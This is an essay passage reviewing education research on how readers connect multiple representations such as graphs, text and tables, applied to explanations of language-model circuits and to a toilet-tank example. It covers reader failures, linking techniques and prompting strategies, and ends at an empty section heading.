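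Readers can fail to connect representations even in tasks that seem trivial. Ainsworth recounts that Lesh, Post and Behr (1987) asked pupils which of three pictures had one third of its area shaded. Only 25% of the 12- to 13-year-olds picked the right one, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

### Using one display and ignoring the other

In *Student perceptions of aspects of algebraic function using multiple representation software*, Yerushalmy (1991) examined 35 fourteen-year-olds after an intensive three-month course that used software to present functions in several forms. The students made original conjectures and understood functions better than before, but they did not spontaneously connect their algebra with what they saw on the graphs. According to Ainsworth, only 12% of them gave answers that involved both visual and numerical considerations.

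That is about four students. They made as many errors as those who used a single form, though a group this small could hardly have shown a difference. More worryingly, students seemed unaware when their answers in different forms contradicted each other. This matters because noticing contradictions is one of the main benefits of having a second form.

In *Student Understanding of the Cartesian Connection*, Knuth (2000) found a similar preference in a larger group. He gave problems about functions to 178 students, whose courses ranged from first-year algebra to calculus. They relied overwhelmingly on algebra, even when a graph seemed more suitable.

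Not every class behaves this way. In Pierce (1999), students switched freely between algebra and graphs, though they seldom used tables unless told to. In a questionnaire, 42% said they looked at the graph very often when a problem involved a function, while 4% said the same of a table. Their switching shows that they were willing to use more than one display, but it is weaker evidence that they connected them, because a student can leave the algebra and start again from the graph without using anything from the earlier work.

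### How similarly children act on two displays

A researcher has to compare what people do on each display to find out whether they transfer anything from one to the other. Ainsworth, Bibby and Wood did this with CENTS, a program that teaches children to estimate answers to multiplication problems. They found that children learned from two pictures or two mathematical displays, but not from one of each. Ainsworth's thesis gives the details.

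Suppose a child estimates 64 × 56 by rounding down to 60 × 50. The program then asks how far off the estimate will be, and the child answers on two displays. The exact answer is 3,584, so an estimate of 3,000 is about 16% too low. On an archery target, where each ring covers ten percentage points, the right prediction is the second ring from the centre. On a numerical display, it is −16. On the "splatwall", a picture of a wall with paintballs thrown at it, it is a spot somewhat below the middle. On a histogram, it is the 10–20% band.

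Children who understand how two displays correspond should make the same prediction on both, even if the prediction is wrong. The consistency of their predictions across displays can therefore improve independently of their accuracy.

The first study involved 48 children aged nine and ten, in four groups of 12. One group had two pictures (the target and the splatwall), one had two mathematical displays (the histogram and the numbers), and one had a mixed pair (the target and the numbers). These three groups used the program twice, for 80 to 100 minutes in total, while the fourth group only took the tests. The second study had the same design, but its 48 children were the ones their teachers considered best at mathematics, and the groups with the program used it four times, for 150 to 220 minutes in total.

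In the table below, "error" comes from a paper test given before and after the lessons. It is the number of categories, up to eight, by which the children misjudged how far off their estimates were. "Agreement" is the correlation between their predictions on the two displays in the first and last sessions, averaged over the two methods of simplifying the numbers. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

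| Group | First study: error | First study: agreement | Second study: error | Second study: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 3.46 → 2.44 | 0.37 → 0.57 | 3.82 → 2.27 | 0.27 → 0.66 |
| Two mathematical displays | 3.06 → 2.28 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 4.53 → 2.07 | 0.38 → 0.72 |
| Mixed pair | 3.06 → 2.67 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 4.60 → 1.99 | 0.17 → 0.11 |
| Tests only | 3.26 → 3.58 | – | 4.81 → 4.04 | – |

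All three groups that used the program learned to estimate. But in the first study, the mixed group did not get significantly better at judging how far off their estimates were, and their predictions on the two displays came no closer together.

The individual displays don't seem to have caused the problem, since the target worked well beside the splatwall and the numbers worked well beside the histogram. Ainsworth concluded that the combination was responsible, but she also pointed out that no group had the splatwall with the histogram, so the problem could still be specific to the one mixed pair she tested. The other two groups' increases in agreement also narrowly missed statistical significance in the first study, though they were clear in the second.

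#### When test scores hide the failure

The second study is more useful for anyone judging an explanation. The mixed group caught up completely on the paper test, but the children's predictions on the two displays were still almost unrelated after four sessions. An evaluator with only the test scores would conclude that the extra practice had solved the problem.

They apparently managed this by giving up on the target and learning from the numbers alone. In the program's records, their predictions on the numerical display improved from about 19 percentage points off to about 11, while their predictions on the target stayed a little over one ring off. Ainsworth considers their decision sensible because the numerical display showed the size of the error more precisely than the target did, and also showed its direction.

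Whether ignoring a display is a failure depends on why the author included it. It isn't a failure if the display was an alternative for readers who prefer pictures. But a display meant to correct a misreading of another display can't do that if readers ignore it, and good test scores won't reveal the problem.

#### What agreement measures

One objection to this measure is that a child who understood estimation perfectly could predict accurately on each display separately, so the predictions would agree without any translation. Ainsworth answers that if children were doing this, it shouldn't matter which two displays appear together. But children predicted more accurately on the target when it appeared beside the splatwall than beside the numbers.

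Correlation can also be high when a child has matched the two representations wrongly. A child might consistently use the centre of the target for 1%, the next ring for 2% and the one after that for 50%. The predictions would rise and fall together even though the child had misunderstood the rings. To catch this, Ainsworth also counted how many bands apart the two predictions were. The result was much the same. In the last session of the second study, the average gap was about one band for the mixed pair, half a band for the pictures and a third of a band for the mathematical displays.

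Neither measure covers all of translation, though. CENTS tested whether children could find the same value in two places, but not whether they could work out what a change in one display would imply for a different kind of information in the other. The Dallas displays require the second skill.

### Matching by appearance

We would expect children to connect the two pictures, because both showed accuracy as distance from a goal and the children used the mouse to mark both. Their success with the mathematical pair is more surprising, because a histogram and a row of digits look nothing alike, and children marked one with the mouse and typed into the other. Ainsworth suggests that the children connected them by matching the numbers printed on both. An earlier study by DuFour-Janvier, Bednarz and Bélanger (1987) found that children believed two representations were equivalent only if the same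 numbers appeared in both.

This strategy happened to give the right answer in CENTS, but it misleads elsewhere, as when children read a graph as a picture. When asked to choose a graph of a cyclist's speed over a hill, they tend to pick one shaped like a hill, although the correct graph is shaped like a valley.

#### An odd-one-out test

Ainsworth and Van Labeke tested more directly whether students could see correspondences, using DEMIST, their simulation of predators and prey. In some of their questions, students saw four displays and had to pick the one that showed different data from the others. Students who judged by appearance could choose wrongly, because a table and a curve can show the same data while two similar curves show different data.

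Eighteen undergraduates took a multiple-choice test before and after using the simulation. Every question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, such as what happens to the prey if some predators disappear | 41.2% | 61.3% |
| A single representation | 52.9% | 59.9% |
| Several representations | 11.8% | 33.8% |

Before using the simulation, the students scored below chance (about 25%) on the questions about several representations, which suggests that something drew them to a wrong answer. The display that looked most different is an obvious candidate, but Ainsworth and Van Labeke don't break down the wrong answers.

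Afterwards, the score on questions about how displays related had almost tripled, but it was the only one of the three scores still not significantly above chance. Dynamic linking let students act on one display and see the effect on others, yet they ended up much better at questions about populations or a single display.

However, the evidence is thin. Judging from the statistics, the analysis covered 17 students, and the percentages are consistent with two questions about several representations before the lesson and four after it. If so, the below-chance score was four right answers out of 34. The study had no comparison group, and the second test included new and harder questions.

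The records of what students did on screen are more reliable. Although students opened an average of 73 of the 80 available displays and spent 72% of their time with three or four open at once, they entered 98% of their predictions about the populations on the graph of population over time. The time they spent on each type of display also correlated strongly (0.85) with whether the program had opened it at the start. Students mostly worked with the displays they were first shown, so an author's choice of opening view may matter more than the number of other views available.

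### Reading each display correctly but separately

Some readers make no mistakes with either display and still fail to connect them. Tabachneck, Leonardo and Simon (1994), in *How Does an Expert Use a Graph?*, studied reasoning in economics, where supply and demand graphs usually come with a written account. In Ainsworth's summary, novices did well on quantitative problems when they could read the answer off the graph, but badly when they had to explain or justify an answer. They did not try to combine the line graphs with the written information. The same pattern appeared when they drew graphs themselves. Experts tied their verbal explanations closely to the graph.

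A student can read the price off a supply and demand graph by finding where the two lines cross. Explaining why the price rises when supply falls requires connecting a shift in one line with the text's description of what buyers and sellers do. Novices can find the price as well as experts can, so we need to ask for an explanation to tell them apart.

Leonardo, Tabachneck and Simon also worked on CaMeRa, a computer model of the expert's skill that combines pictorial and verbal reasoning when solving problems. Such a model can describe what experts do, but it doesn't establish how a novice could learn to do it.

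The link a reader is missing can be small. Schoenfeld, Smith and Arcavi (1993) watched one student work over several sessions with software that linked equations to graphs. She appeared to have mastered the main parts of the topic both as algebra and as graphs, and could, for instance, write the equation of a line from its slope and intercept. Yet she didn't realise that putting a value of *x* into *y* = *x* + 8 would give her the matching *y*, and without this link much of what she did with the graphs went wrong.

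The clearest sign that readers aren't connecting two representations is that they aren't bothered when the two contradict each other. When DuFour-Janvier and colleagues had children do subtractions both on an abacus and in writing, they often didn't recognise that the two corresponded and were unconcerned if they got different answers. The children seemed to regard the abacus and the written subtraction as separate exercises, each with its own answer.

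Ainsworth also recounts that Kozma's chemists turned one representation into another as part of reaching conclusions with colleagues, whereas the students did not make their own representations to help them think or talk to one another. A reader who is asked about a graph and spontaneously sketches it differently, or puts it into words for someone else, is behaving like the chemists.

### Recognising the failures in someone reading a circuit

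No great leap is needed to imagine the same behaviour with the Dallas displays:

| Failure | Behaviour that reveals it | Example with the Dallas displays |
|---|---|---|
| Using one display and ignoring the other | The reader's answers contain nothing that only the other display shows | The reader retells the prose fluently but leaves out the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", which only the graph includes |
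| Matching by appearance | The reader links things that share a word, colour or shape, and misses links without one | The reader takes the output "Texas" in the table for the box marked "Texas" |
| Reading each correctly but separately | The reader reports both displays accurately but can't use one to explain the other, or leaves a contradiction standing | The reader knows that suppressing "Texas" gives "Albany" and that an arrow runs from "Texas" to "Austin", but can't relate the two facts |

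The mistake over "Texas" is easy to make because, in Lin's table, the model outputs the word "Texas" when somebody suppresses the "capital" step. A reader who matches by name may conclude that the suppression switches on the "Texas" box. But that box is a group of features partway through the computation, and it was already active before the suppression. The better interpretation is that the model still gets as far as the state but no longer goes on to its capital.

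Watching where people look or click has limited value, as the busy screens in DEMIST show. Schwartz and Dreyfus (1993) tried to improve on counting switches between algebra, tables and graphs by recording whether students carried all the relevant information across. A student might switch four times but carry everything across only twice, so frequent switching doesn't prove that a reader has connected the displays. Nor does a lack of switching prove that the reader is lost, since one of their students solved the problem quickly using algebra alone.

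The Dallas example also has a weakness as a test. Most adults know that Austin is the capital of Texas, so even if they have never looked at the graph, they can predict that a model missing its "Texas" step will have trouble producing "Austin". The same objection applies to the CENTS measure, since a reader can give matching answers from two displays by relying on knowledge of the subject. In the Dallas example, that knowledge is about Texas and not even about the model that the displays describe. A test for circuit readers needs questions that general knowledge can't answer.

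### How far the evidence carries to circuit readers

Most of these studies concern schoolchildren or undergraduates doing tasks their teachers set. Someone who reads an attribution graph is more likely to be an adult with a technical background who chose to read it and can take as long as necessary. The percentages, such as the 12% of Yerushalmy's pupils who combined two displays, therefore don't carry over to interpretability researchers.

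The studies of chemists and economists also give grounds for optimism, because they show that trained people can fluently connect the displays of their own field. Pierce's students moved between algebra and graphs without prompting, and the chemistry students in Stieff and colleagues' study mostly chose well between a graph and a molecular model.

On the other hand, the children in the second CENTS study were the strongest in their classes at mathematics and practiced for a few hours, about twice as long as those in the first. Even so, the mixed group didn't connect the two displays, although it learned to estimate very well. Able ten-year-olds aren't researchers, but the result counts against the idea that capable readers will automatically connect representations.

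Prior knowledge of the subject may not be enough either. Brna (1996), whom Ainsworth cites, found that fairly competent programmers had trouble with a new visual programming notation. Although they had information about its elements, they failed to map those elements clearly onto what they already knew about programming. A machine learning engineer who opens an attribution graph for the first time is in a similar position.

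#### Learning the displays and learning from them

A more serious limitation, which Ainsworth suspects of short experiments in general, is that participants are still learning to read the displays when they are tested. This criticism fits the first CENTS study and DEMIST fairly well, but it fits Yerushalmy's study less well because her pupils had three months.

This is a real weakness for a theory of how people learn over a school year, but it matters less for explanations of language models, because their readers are usually in the same situation as the students. They meet an unfamiliar format and an unfamiliar mechanism together, often in a single sitting. A reader who spends an hour with a published circuit will probably spend much of it working out what the nodes and arrows are. Experiments on people at this stage are a reasonable guide to what such readers will do, though a poor one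 to what they could do after a year.

Researchers who read attribution graphs every week probably fall somewhere between the novices and the experts in these studies. They know the format, but each new graph shows a mechanism they haven't seen before. Kozma's chemists could use chemistry they already knew to move between a spectrum and a diagram. Circuit researchers can use what they know about the mechanisms that tend to turn up in language models to guess how the displays correspond, but they don't know in advance how a particular model handled a particular prompt. Knowing the common mechanisms can also mislead them. Someone who has seen many two-step circuits may see another one in a graph where most of the effect goes through a shortcut.

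#### Differences in the displays

An attribution graph with prose and a table is a mixed set, and mixed sets did worst in CENTS, so readers may struggle to connect the Dallas displays. But the target and the numerical display in CENTS had no words or numbers in common, while the Dallas displays all use the word "Texas". If shared numbers helped the children connect the mathematical displays, shared labels should help here, provided that each label always refers to the same thing.

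Translating between the Dallas graph and the table is harder than translating between the displays in CENTS, though. Both CENTS displays showed the size of a single error, so children only had to find the same value twice. The Dallas graph shows estimated effects, while the table shows outputs. Matching labels helps readers find the right box, but to connect the effects to the outputs they also have to reason about what happens when a step is removed.

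An unnoticed contradiction is also more serious in interpretability research than in an arithmetic lesson. When a child gets one answer on the abacus and another in writing, a teacher can point out which is right. When an intervention result doesn't fit an attribution graph, nobody has a correct answer to check against, so the discrepancy may be the only sign that the explanation is wrong. A reviewer who reads each display correctly but doesn't compare them would miss it.

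## Showing the correspondences on the page or screen

An author can do part of the translation for readers by building it into the displays. The options range from giving each part the same name in every display, which needs no software, to using a program that redraws every display when a reader changes one.

To try them on a toilet tank, suppose an explanation has a cutaway drawing, a written account and a graph of the water level over time. Pressing the handle lifts the outlet valve, and the water rushes into the bowl. The float drops with the water and opens the inlet valve. Once the tank is nearly empty, the outlet valve falls shut, and the water rises until the float closes the inlet valve. On the graph, one flush is a flat line, a steep drop, a slower rise and another flat line.

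To find out why the line goes flat again, a reader has to match that point on the graph with the float's position in the drawing, and then work out that the float has just shut off the water. Most links help only with the matching:

| Link | Work it saves the reader | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same name throughout | Deciding whether two words mean the same part | Searching for the part |
| Shared colours and numbers | Most of the searching | Understanding why the parts correspond |
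| Text beside the part it describes | Looking back and forth while remembering the text | Relating parts that are far apart |
| Highlighting on selection | Searching, for any item the reader selects | Understanding why the items correspond |
| Dynamic linking | Working out what a change in one display does to another | Explaining the change and predicting the next one |
| Merging two displays | Moving between them | Reading a more crowded display |

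### Names, colours and numbers

If the drawing labels a part "float", the text should use that word throughout, even though many writers learned at school to avoid repeating a word. Someone who knows how the tank works will recognise "the ball" as the float immediately, but a newcomer has to decide whether it is another part.

Different things also need different names. In the Dallas displays, labeling the box "Texas features" and the result in the table "output: Texas" would make readers much less likely to confuse the two.

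Consistent names help readers recognise a match once they are looking at both parts, but readers still have to find those parts. Colours and numbers speed up the search. If the float is blue in the drawing and the word "float" is blue in the text, a reader can jump from one to the other. Numbers work better for stages, so the steep drop on the graph and the sentence about the outlet valve could both be labelled 2. Numbers also work for readers who can't tell the colours apart. A colour has to mean the same thing everywhere, though. If blue stands for the float in the drawing and for cold water in the graph, readers will see a connection that doesn't exist.

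Psychologists call such marks signals or cues. Three meta-analyses estimate how much they help. *Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning* (Richter, Scheiter and Eitel, 2016) pools studies of marks that connect a text to a picture, the closest match to the present problem. *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (Alpizar, Adesope and Wong, 2020) covers signals more generally. *Effects of cueing interventions on online learning outcomes* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers online lessons, mostly videos, and counts subtitles and teachers' gestures as cues.

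| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | 27 studies | *r* = 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations | 95% interval for *r*: 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Alpizar and colleagues | 44 effects from 29 studies | *d* = 0.38 | Individual effects from small to large |
| Ma and colleagues | 51 effects from 40 studies | *g* = 0.32 | 95% interval: 0.14 to 0.50; individual effects from −1.48 to 3.23 |

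The averages agree well. An effect of 0.35 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But the interval Ma and colleagues give is only for the average effect. Their studies differ so much that the effect in a new lesson could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to 1.5. An author can expect signals to help on average but can't assume they will help in a particular explanation.

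Signals seem to help readers remember material (retention) more than they help them apply it to new problems (transfer). The Australian Catholic University cites a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues (2018) with an effect of 0.53 on retention and 0.33 on transfer. This difference makes sense if signals help readers find the relevant information but don't help them reason about it.

The benefit also depends on what readers already know. Richter and colleagues found that signals help mainly people with little prior knowledge. A specialist who can already find the parts gains little from having them coloured in. Vogt, Klepsch and colleagues (2020), in *Learning From Multiple Representations*, also found that prior knowledge changed how much signals helped university students learning computer science.

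Adding more signals may not help either. In the online lessons, five comparisons that combined visual cues with a teacher's gestures or an on-screen tutor averaged −0.64, although the interval just reaches zero. However, *Is it not too redundant?* (2026) reports that overlapping signals in a software tutorial reduced unnecessary mental load and improved retention. These results are too few to show whether extra signals help, but if everything on a page is coloured, the colour will not direct readers to any particular part.

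### Putting text beside the part it describes

When a caption or paragraph is far from the picture, readers have to remember a sentence while they look for the part it describes. Placing the sentence next to the part removes this work. Schroeder and Cenkci (2018), in *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, pooled 58 comparisons with 2,426 learners and found an average effect of 0.63 in favour of placing text near pictures. That is nearly twice the effect of signals, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different materials.

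Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2019), a German review of this meta-analysis for teachers, breaks the average down:

| Material | Comparisons | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheets | 28 | 0.80 |
| Computer-based material | 20 | 0.50 |
| Static pictures | 48 | 0.68 |
| Interactive pictures | 5 | 0.24 |
| Text and picture that don't duplicate each other | 28 | 0.74 |
| Text that makes sense alone | 25 | 0.60 |
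| Picture that makes sense alone | 4 | 0.26 (not significant) |

The benefit was large when neither display repeated the other, which is usual for a diagram of an unfamiliar mechanism. It was also large for adults (0.72). However, most of the evidence comes from static pictures. The effect for interactive pictures is much smaller and is based on five comparisons, so someone building an interactive page shouldn't expect the full 0.63.

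Integrating text and picture doesn't always help. Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning (2020) varied both the distance between text and picture and the use of signals, then tried in a second experiment to replicate an earlier result with its original materials. They found no benefit from integration. By contrast, in an experiment in *Realistic details impact learners independently of split-attention effects* (2023), people who had 60 seconds to study a labelled picture remembered less when the labels were apart from it. Time pressure may explain part of the difference, since readers with plenty of time can make up for a bad layout by looking back and forth.

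Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, point out that the reason placement helps is still unclear. They systematically reviewed the evidence because nobody had yet done so. The usual explanation is that searching uses up working memory that readers need for learning. For an author, whether placement saves memory or just time matters less than whether readers make the connection.

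Readers can also place the text themselves. Clearinghouse Unterricht describes an experiment by Tindall-Ford and colleagues (2015) in which 48 seventh-grade pupils studied angles in geometry. One group had the text separate from the diagram, one had it inside the diagram, and one moved each piece of text into place on a computer. The pupils who moved the text did about as well as those who were given it in place, and both groups did much better than the group with separate text.

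Even the best layout can't put every piece of text next to all the parts it describes. The sentence "the float closes the inlet valve" is about two parts at opposite ends of an arm, and it can be next to only one of them. A paragraph about the whole refill doesn't belong at any single place in the drawing. For text like this, the author has to rely on numbers or highlighting.

### Highlighting what the reader selects

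On a screen, the author can hide the connections until the reader selects something. Selecting the word "float" could highlight the float in the drawing, and selecting a point on the graph could highlight the matching sentence. This keeps the page uncluttered, and selecting a sentence about two distant parts can highlight both. But readers have to know they can select things and think to do it, so highlighting works better as an addition to printed names and numbers than as a replacement.

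Researchers in data visualisation have tested links of this kind between articles and charts. Zhi, Ottley and Metoyer (2019), in *Linking and Layout*, had 180 people read data stories online and measured their engagement, comprehension and recall. In the linked versions, selecting a passage highlighted the corresponding part of the chart, and vice versa. Linking increased engagement, and it improved recall when the story was a slideshow. The slideshow layout, rather than the linking, improved comprehension. Lallé, Toker and Conati (2021), in *Gaze-Driven Adaptive Interventions for Magazine-Style Narrative Visualizations*, used an eye tracker so that readers didn't have to select anything. When someone read a sentence about data in the chart, the system highlighted the matching part. This helped people who were poor at reading charts and made no difference to those who were good at it, a pattern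 similar to the results for signals and prior knowledge.

Highlighting leaves readers to work out why two items correspond. Seufert's *Supporting Coherence Formation in Learning from Multiple Representations* distinguishes connections between corresponding elements from those between corresponding structures. The float in the drawing and the word "float" are corresponding elements. The relation between the float and the inlet valve is a structure, and it appears as an arm in the drawing, as the verb "closes" in the text and as the point where the line flattens on the graph. A reader can click on every part, see every match light up and still not realise that the arm, the verb and the point on the graph show the same relation.

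Authors can highlight a relation as well as its parts, for example by lighting up the arm and the verb "closes" together. This brings readers closer to the structure, but they still need the sentence for the explanation. The same is true when a sentence about a circuit is linked to the nodes of its graph.

### Dynamic linking and merged displays

In a dynamically linked version of the tank, dragging the water surface down in the drawing would also lower the float, open the inlet valve and lower the line on the graph. The software works out what the change does, so readers don't have to.

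Merging two displays removes the need to look up which parts correspond. For example, the author could draw the graph right beside the tank, at the same scale, so that the line is always at the same height as the water. This works because both displays show height. The written account can't be merged with the graph as neatly, and forcing several displays into one can make the result harder to read than the originals.

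Van der Meij and de Jong compared these options in *Learning with Multiple Representations* (2003). They randomly assigned 90 students aged 16 to 18, from four vocational schools, to use separate, dynamically linked, or integrated displays in a simulation about moments. The students took a test before and after using the simulation and rated its difficulty five times while using it.

The differences between the three groups were not significant, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any version, but it doesn't prove that they are equally good either. With about 30 students per group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is twice the average effect of signals. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit from linking.

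A second published comparison, van der Meij and de Jong's (2006) *Supporting students' learning with multiple representations in a dynamic simulation-based learning environment*, again used the topic of moments, with displays that were separate and unlinked, separate and linked, or integrated and linked. Patwardhan and Murthy (2017), in *Designing Reciprocative Dynamic Linking to improve learners' Representational Competence in interactive learning environments*, report that linking the separate displays did not improve learning, but integrating the linked displays improved it somewhat. There was little sign of transfer. The experiment had no integrated but unlinked version, so we can't tell whether integrating the displays would have helped without linking them.

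These results are disappointing for such an expensive feature. An author who can merge two displays sensibly should probably try that before building software to link them.

#### The objection that readers only watch

Dynamic linking may fail because readers never have to predict how the graph will change if it responds whenever they move the float. Patwardhan and Murthy cite Ainsworth's warning that automatic links can leave learners passive and discourage them from thinking about how one display translates into another. They also cite Lowe's concern that following simultaneous changes in different places can overload readers. A reader watching the float, for example, may miss what happens on the graph.

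Records from the DEMIST simulation fit this objection. In an hour, 17 students had the software transfer a selection or change from one display to others about a thousand times, or roughly 60 times each. But they scored poorly on questions about how the displays relate, so there is little sign that they learned to connect the displays without the software's help.

The strength of the objection depends on what the linked display is for. Ainsworth considers dynamic linking a fairly easy way to support the constraining function, but less helpful for the constructing function than people had hoped. Seeing a full tank beside a flat line may be enough to stop readers from taking the line for an empty tank, but watching the linked display probably isn't enough to teach them to predict the graph of a tank they haven't seen.

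One remedy is to let readers act on every display. In most linked software, they can change only one and watch the rest follow. Patwardhan and Murthy built a version for engineering students learning how signals look in time and in frequency. Twelve students could change only one of two linked displays (equations or graphs) and watch the other respond, while another 12 could choose which one to change. The second group did better on tasks that required applying or analysing a procedure. Acting in both directions plausibly helps because translating each way is a separate skill. But the groups were very small, and both had dynamic links, so the experiment doesn't test whether links are better than no links.

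#### Removing the links as readers improve

Another answer to the objection is to treat links as temporary. Van Labeke and Ainsworth (2002), in *Representational decisions when learning population dynamics with an instructional simulation*, propose giving newcomers fully linked displays and then reducing the support as their knowledge improves, so that they gradually take over the mapping themselves. They call this contingent translation. DEMIST has three levels that make it possible:

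| Level | What happens when a student acts on one display | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically linked | The other displays change to match | The student enters a predicted population in a table, and a point appears on the graph |
| Map relation | The corresponding values light up, but nothing changes | The student selects a point on the graph, and the software marks the row in the table |
| Independent | Nothing happens elsewhere | The student has to find the row |

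Ainsworth and Van Labeke planned five levels but had built these three when they described the system. The middle level matters most for fading, because students still get help finding a match but have to work out the effect of a change themselves.

Fading is a sensible reply to the objection, but DEMIST's evaluation didn't test it, because every student had full dynamic linking throughout. Fading also requires knowing when a reader has improved. Teaching software can judge this from test answers, but someone writing a published explanation usually knows nothing about the reader. The writer could instead fade the links from one example to the next. An ordinary flush might have linked displays, a slow refill only highlighting, and a leaking valve just names and numbers. Readers who already know the mechanism should be able to turn the links off from the start.

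### Choosing the lightest link that works

More machinery takes longer to build and gives readers more to learn, so it makes sense to start with the simplest link and add to it only when readers get stuck:

1. Write down a question that readers can answer only by using two of the displays.
2. List the matches they have to make and anything they have to work out from them.
3. Give every part one name, then ask someone new to the mechanism to answer the question aloud.
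4. If that person can't find a match, add a colour or number, then move the text closer, and only then add highlighting.
5. If the person finds the matches but can't tell what a change would do, write a sentence that explains it. Add dynamic linking if readers need to try many different changes.
6. If readers constantly need both displays at once and the two share a scale or layout, try merging them.

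A reader might wonder which valve in the drawing of the toilet tank lets the water in. Using the names "inlet valve" and "outlet valve" in both the drawing and the text should be enough to answer this. If the text said "the valve" each time, highlighting could show which valve was meant, but so could adding "inlet" or "outlet".

Readers also need to know where the toilet's float is while the line on the graph rises. Matching names don't help much with this, because the graph doesn't show the float. The author could number the stages of the flush on the graph and put a small drawing of the tank under each number. An animation would also work, but readers would have to stop it at the right moment, whereas the drawings stay side by side for comparison.

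Suppose readers need to know how the refill changes when less water comes through the inlet valve. Halving the flow makes the rise about half as steep, so the refill takes about twice as long. Two labelled lines on one graph can show this. A slider linked to the graph is worthwhile only if readers need to explore many flow rates, or if the author wants them to discover the rule.

The hardest case is a float that has filled with water and sunk. The inlet valve stays open, yet the graph eventually goes flat, as it does when the tank is working. Colours can connect the sunken float to the open valve, and a dynamic link can show the line levelling off slightly higher than usual, but neither explains why the level stops rising while water is still coming in. The author has to write that the water has reached the overflow pipe and is leaving as fast as it enters.

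## Getting readers to make the connections themselves

An author can explain why the water in the toilet tank stops rising or ask readers to work it out. Readers who try to answer have to look at the drawing and the graph together, and the author can put the explanation below the question. *LINK* (2026), a library of design patterns for educational software, advises authors to make the relationships among representations "perceivable and actionable". Colours, numbers and dynamic linking help readers see the relationships, and questions and exercises have readers use them.

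*Interventions to support learning from multiple external representations* (2020), a review chapter, reports positive effects whether the support came from the materials, from the learner or from a prompt that called for a response. An author can therefore both show readers connections and ask about them. But a question only helps readers who can begin to answer it, so the right question depends on what they already know.

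### Telling readers what each display is for

The easiest method is to tell readers, before they begin, what each display is for. On the tank page, this could take two sentences: "Use the graph to see when the water rises and how fast. Use the drawing to find out which part is responsible."

Students don't necessarily make these connections unaided. Schwonke, Berthold and Renkl (2009), in *How multiple external representations are used*, tracked the gaze of 16 students and found that they weren't aware of what the displays were for. In a follow-up experiment with 30 people, telling students what the diagrams in a set of worked examples were for had a strong effect on learning, partly because it changed where they looked. The size of that change depended partly on their prior knowledge.

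Thirty people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit precisely, but the method takes almost no effort, because an author who has already assigned a function to each display only has to write it down.

### Asking what matches what

A matching question names something in one display and asks for its counterpart in another, such as "Which point on the graph shows the outlet valve falling shut?" The author can also state the match, as in "The outlet valve falls shut at the lowest point of the line."

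Seufert compared statements with questions in an experiment with 86 students of psychology and education. The students studied six displays about how the body uses iron and vitamin C, and the program showed two displays at a time. One pair was a text about a protein that carries iron in the blood and a picture of a reaction between copper and zinc. In the text, the protein releases its iron once the iron gains an electron, and in the picture, the copper gains electrons from the zinc.

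Seufert randomly assigned the students to three groups. One was told the connections ("directive" help), as in "The exchange of electrons is visible in both displays". Another was asked questions ("non-directive" help), such as "Are there corresponding processes in both displays and where are the differences?" The third got no help. Afterwards, the students took a recall test and a comprehension test, which covered inferences, analogies and the main relations between the displays.

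Over the whole sample, directive help led to better recall than non-directive help (16.8 points against 14.9). Seufert had expected the non-directive questions to produce better comprehension because they make readers think, but comprehension didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of help and was slightly higher with directive help.

She also divided the students into thirds by their scores on a biochemistry test they had taken beforehand:

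| Prior knowledge | Average score out of 50 | Recall | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.9 | Worse with non-directive help than with none | Somewhat better with help, but not significantly (*p* = 0.10) |
| Medium | 23.5 | Best with directive help | Better with either kind of help |
| High | 33.5 | Better with directive help | No difference |

Help clearly improved comprehension only in the middle third of students. In the lowest third, it had no clear benefit and did some harm to recall. In the highest third, it made no difference to comprehension, although these students also remembered more when the program stated the connections.

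#### Why prior knowledge matters

A reader who doesn't know what gaining an electron means can't find that event in the text or the picture, so asking them which processes correspond doesn't help. Seufert argues that readers must identify the important parts and relations within each display before they can relate the displays to each other. For readers who can't do this yet, she recommends extra information about the concepts instead of help with matching.

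The help also added text to a screen that already had two difficult displays, and Seufert suspects that this overloaded the weakest students. Students in the middle third knew enough to understand each display but hadn't yet connected them, which is the gap the help addressed. The strongest students could connect the displays on their own, and they probably remembered more after directive help because it repeated the material.

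These explanations are plausible, but some comparisons within a third involved only 18 people. "High" is also relative, since these were psychology and education students who got about two thirds of the points on a biochemistry test. Professional chemists might have found the help annoying.

Signals such as colours, by contrast, mainly help people with little prior knowledge. Readers can use a colour to see where to look even if they don't understand what they are looking at, but they need some knowledge to reason about a question. It is therefore safer to explain the parts and mark the matches before asking complete newcomers anything. For example, readers need to know what a supernode is before they are asked which supernode an intervention changed.

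### Asking for an explanation

A self-explanation prompt is a request for readers to explain something to themselves, usually why a step happens or why two things correspond. For example, a writer might follow the matching question "Which point on the graph shows the float closing the inlet valve?" with the self-explanation prompt "Why does the line go flat there?", which readers can't answer by naming the point.

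An author can leave the prompt open or give readers part of the answer:

- **Open:** "Why does the line go flat at the end?"
- **Assisting:** "The line goes flat because the rising float has ______ the ______ valve."

Berthold, Eysink and Renkl (2009), in *Assisting Self-Explanation Prompts Are More Effective than Open Prompts*, found that both kinds of prompt improved procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out a solution. Assisting prompts were particularly good for conceptual knowledge, because they led people to explain the reasons behind a principle. Without assistance, a reader can easily just describe the graph, with an answer like "because the tank is full", and move on.

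Wider evidence also favors prompts of this kind. *Evidence for Effective uses of Dynamic Visualisations in Science Curriculum Materials* pooled 76 comparisons of different supports and found that prompts for reflection were among the most successful. Cromley is more cautious in *Learning From Multiple Representations: Roles of Task Interventions and Individual Differences*, reporting that self-explanation helps more with inferences than with remembering facts, and that it isn't consistently effective with multiple representations. Readers may first have to learn a display's conventions, such as what the arrows in a physics diagram stand for.

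### Moving the pieces into place

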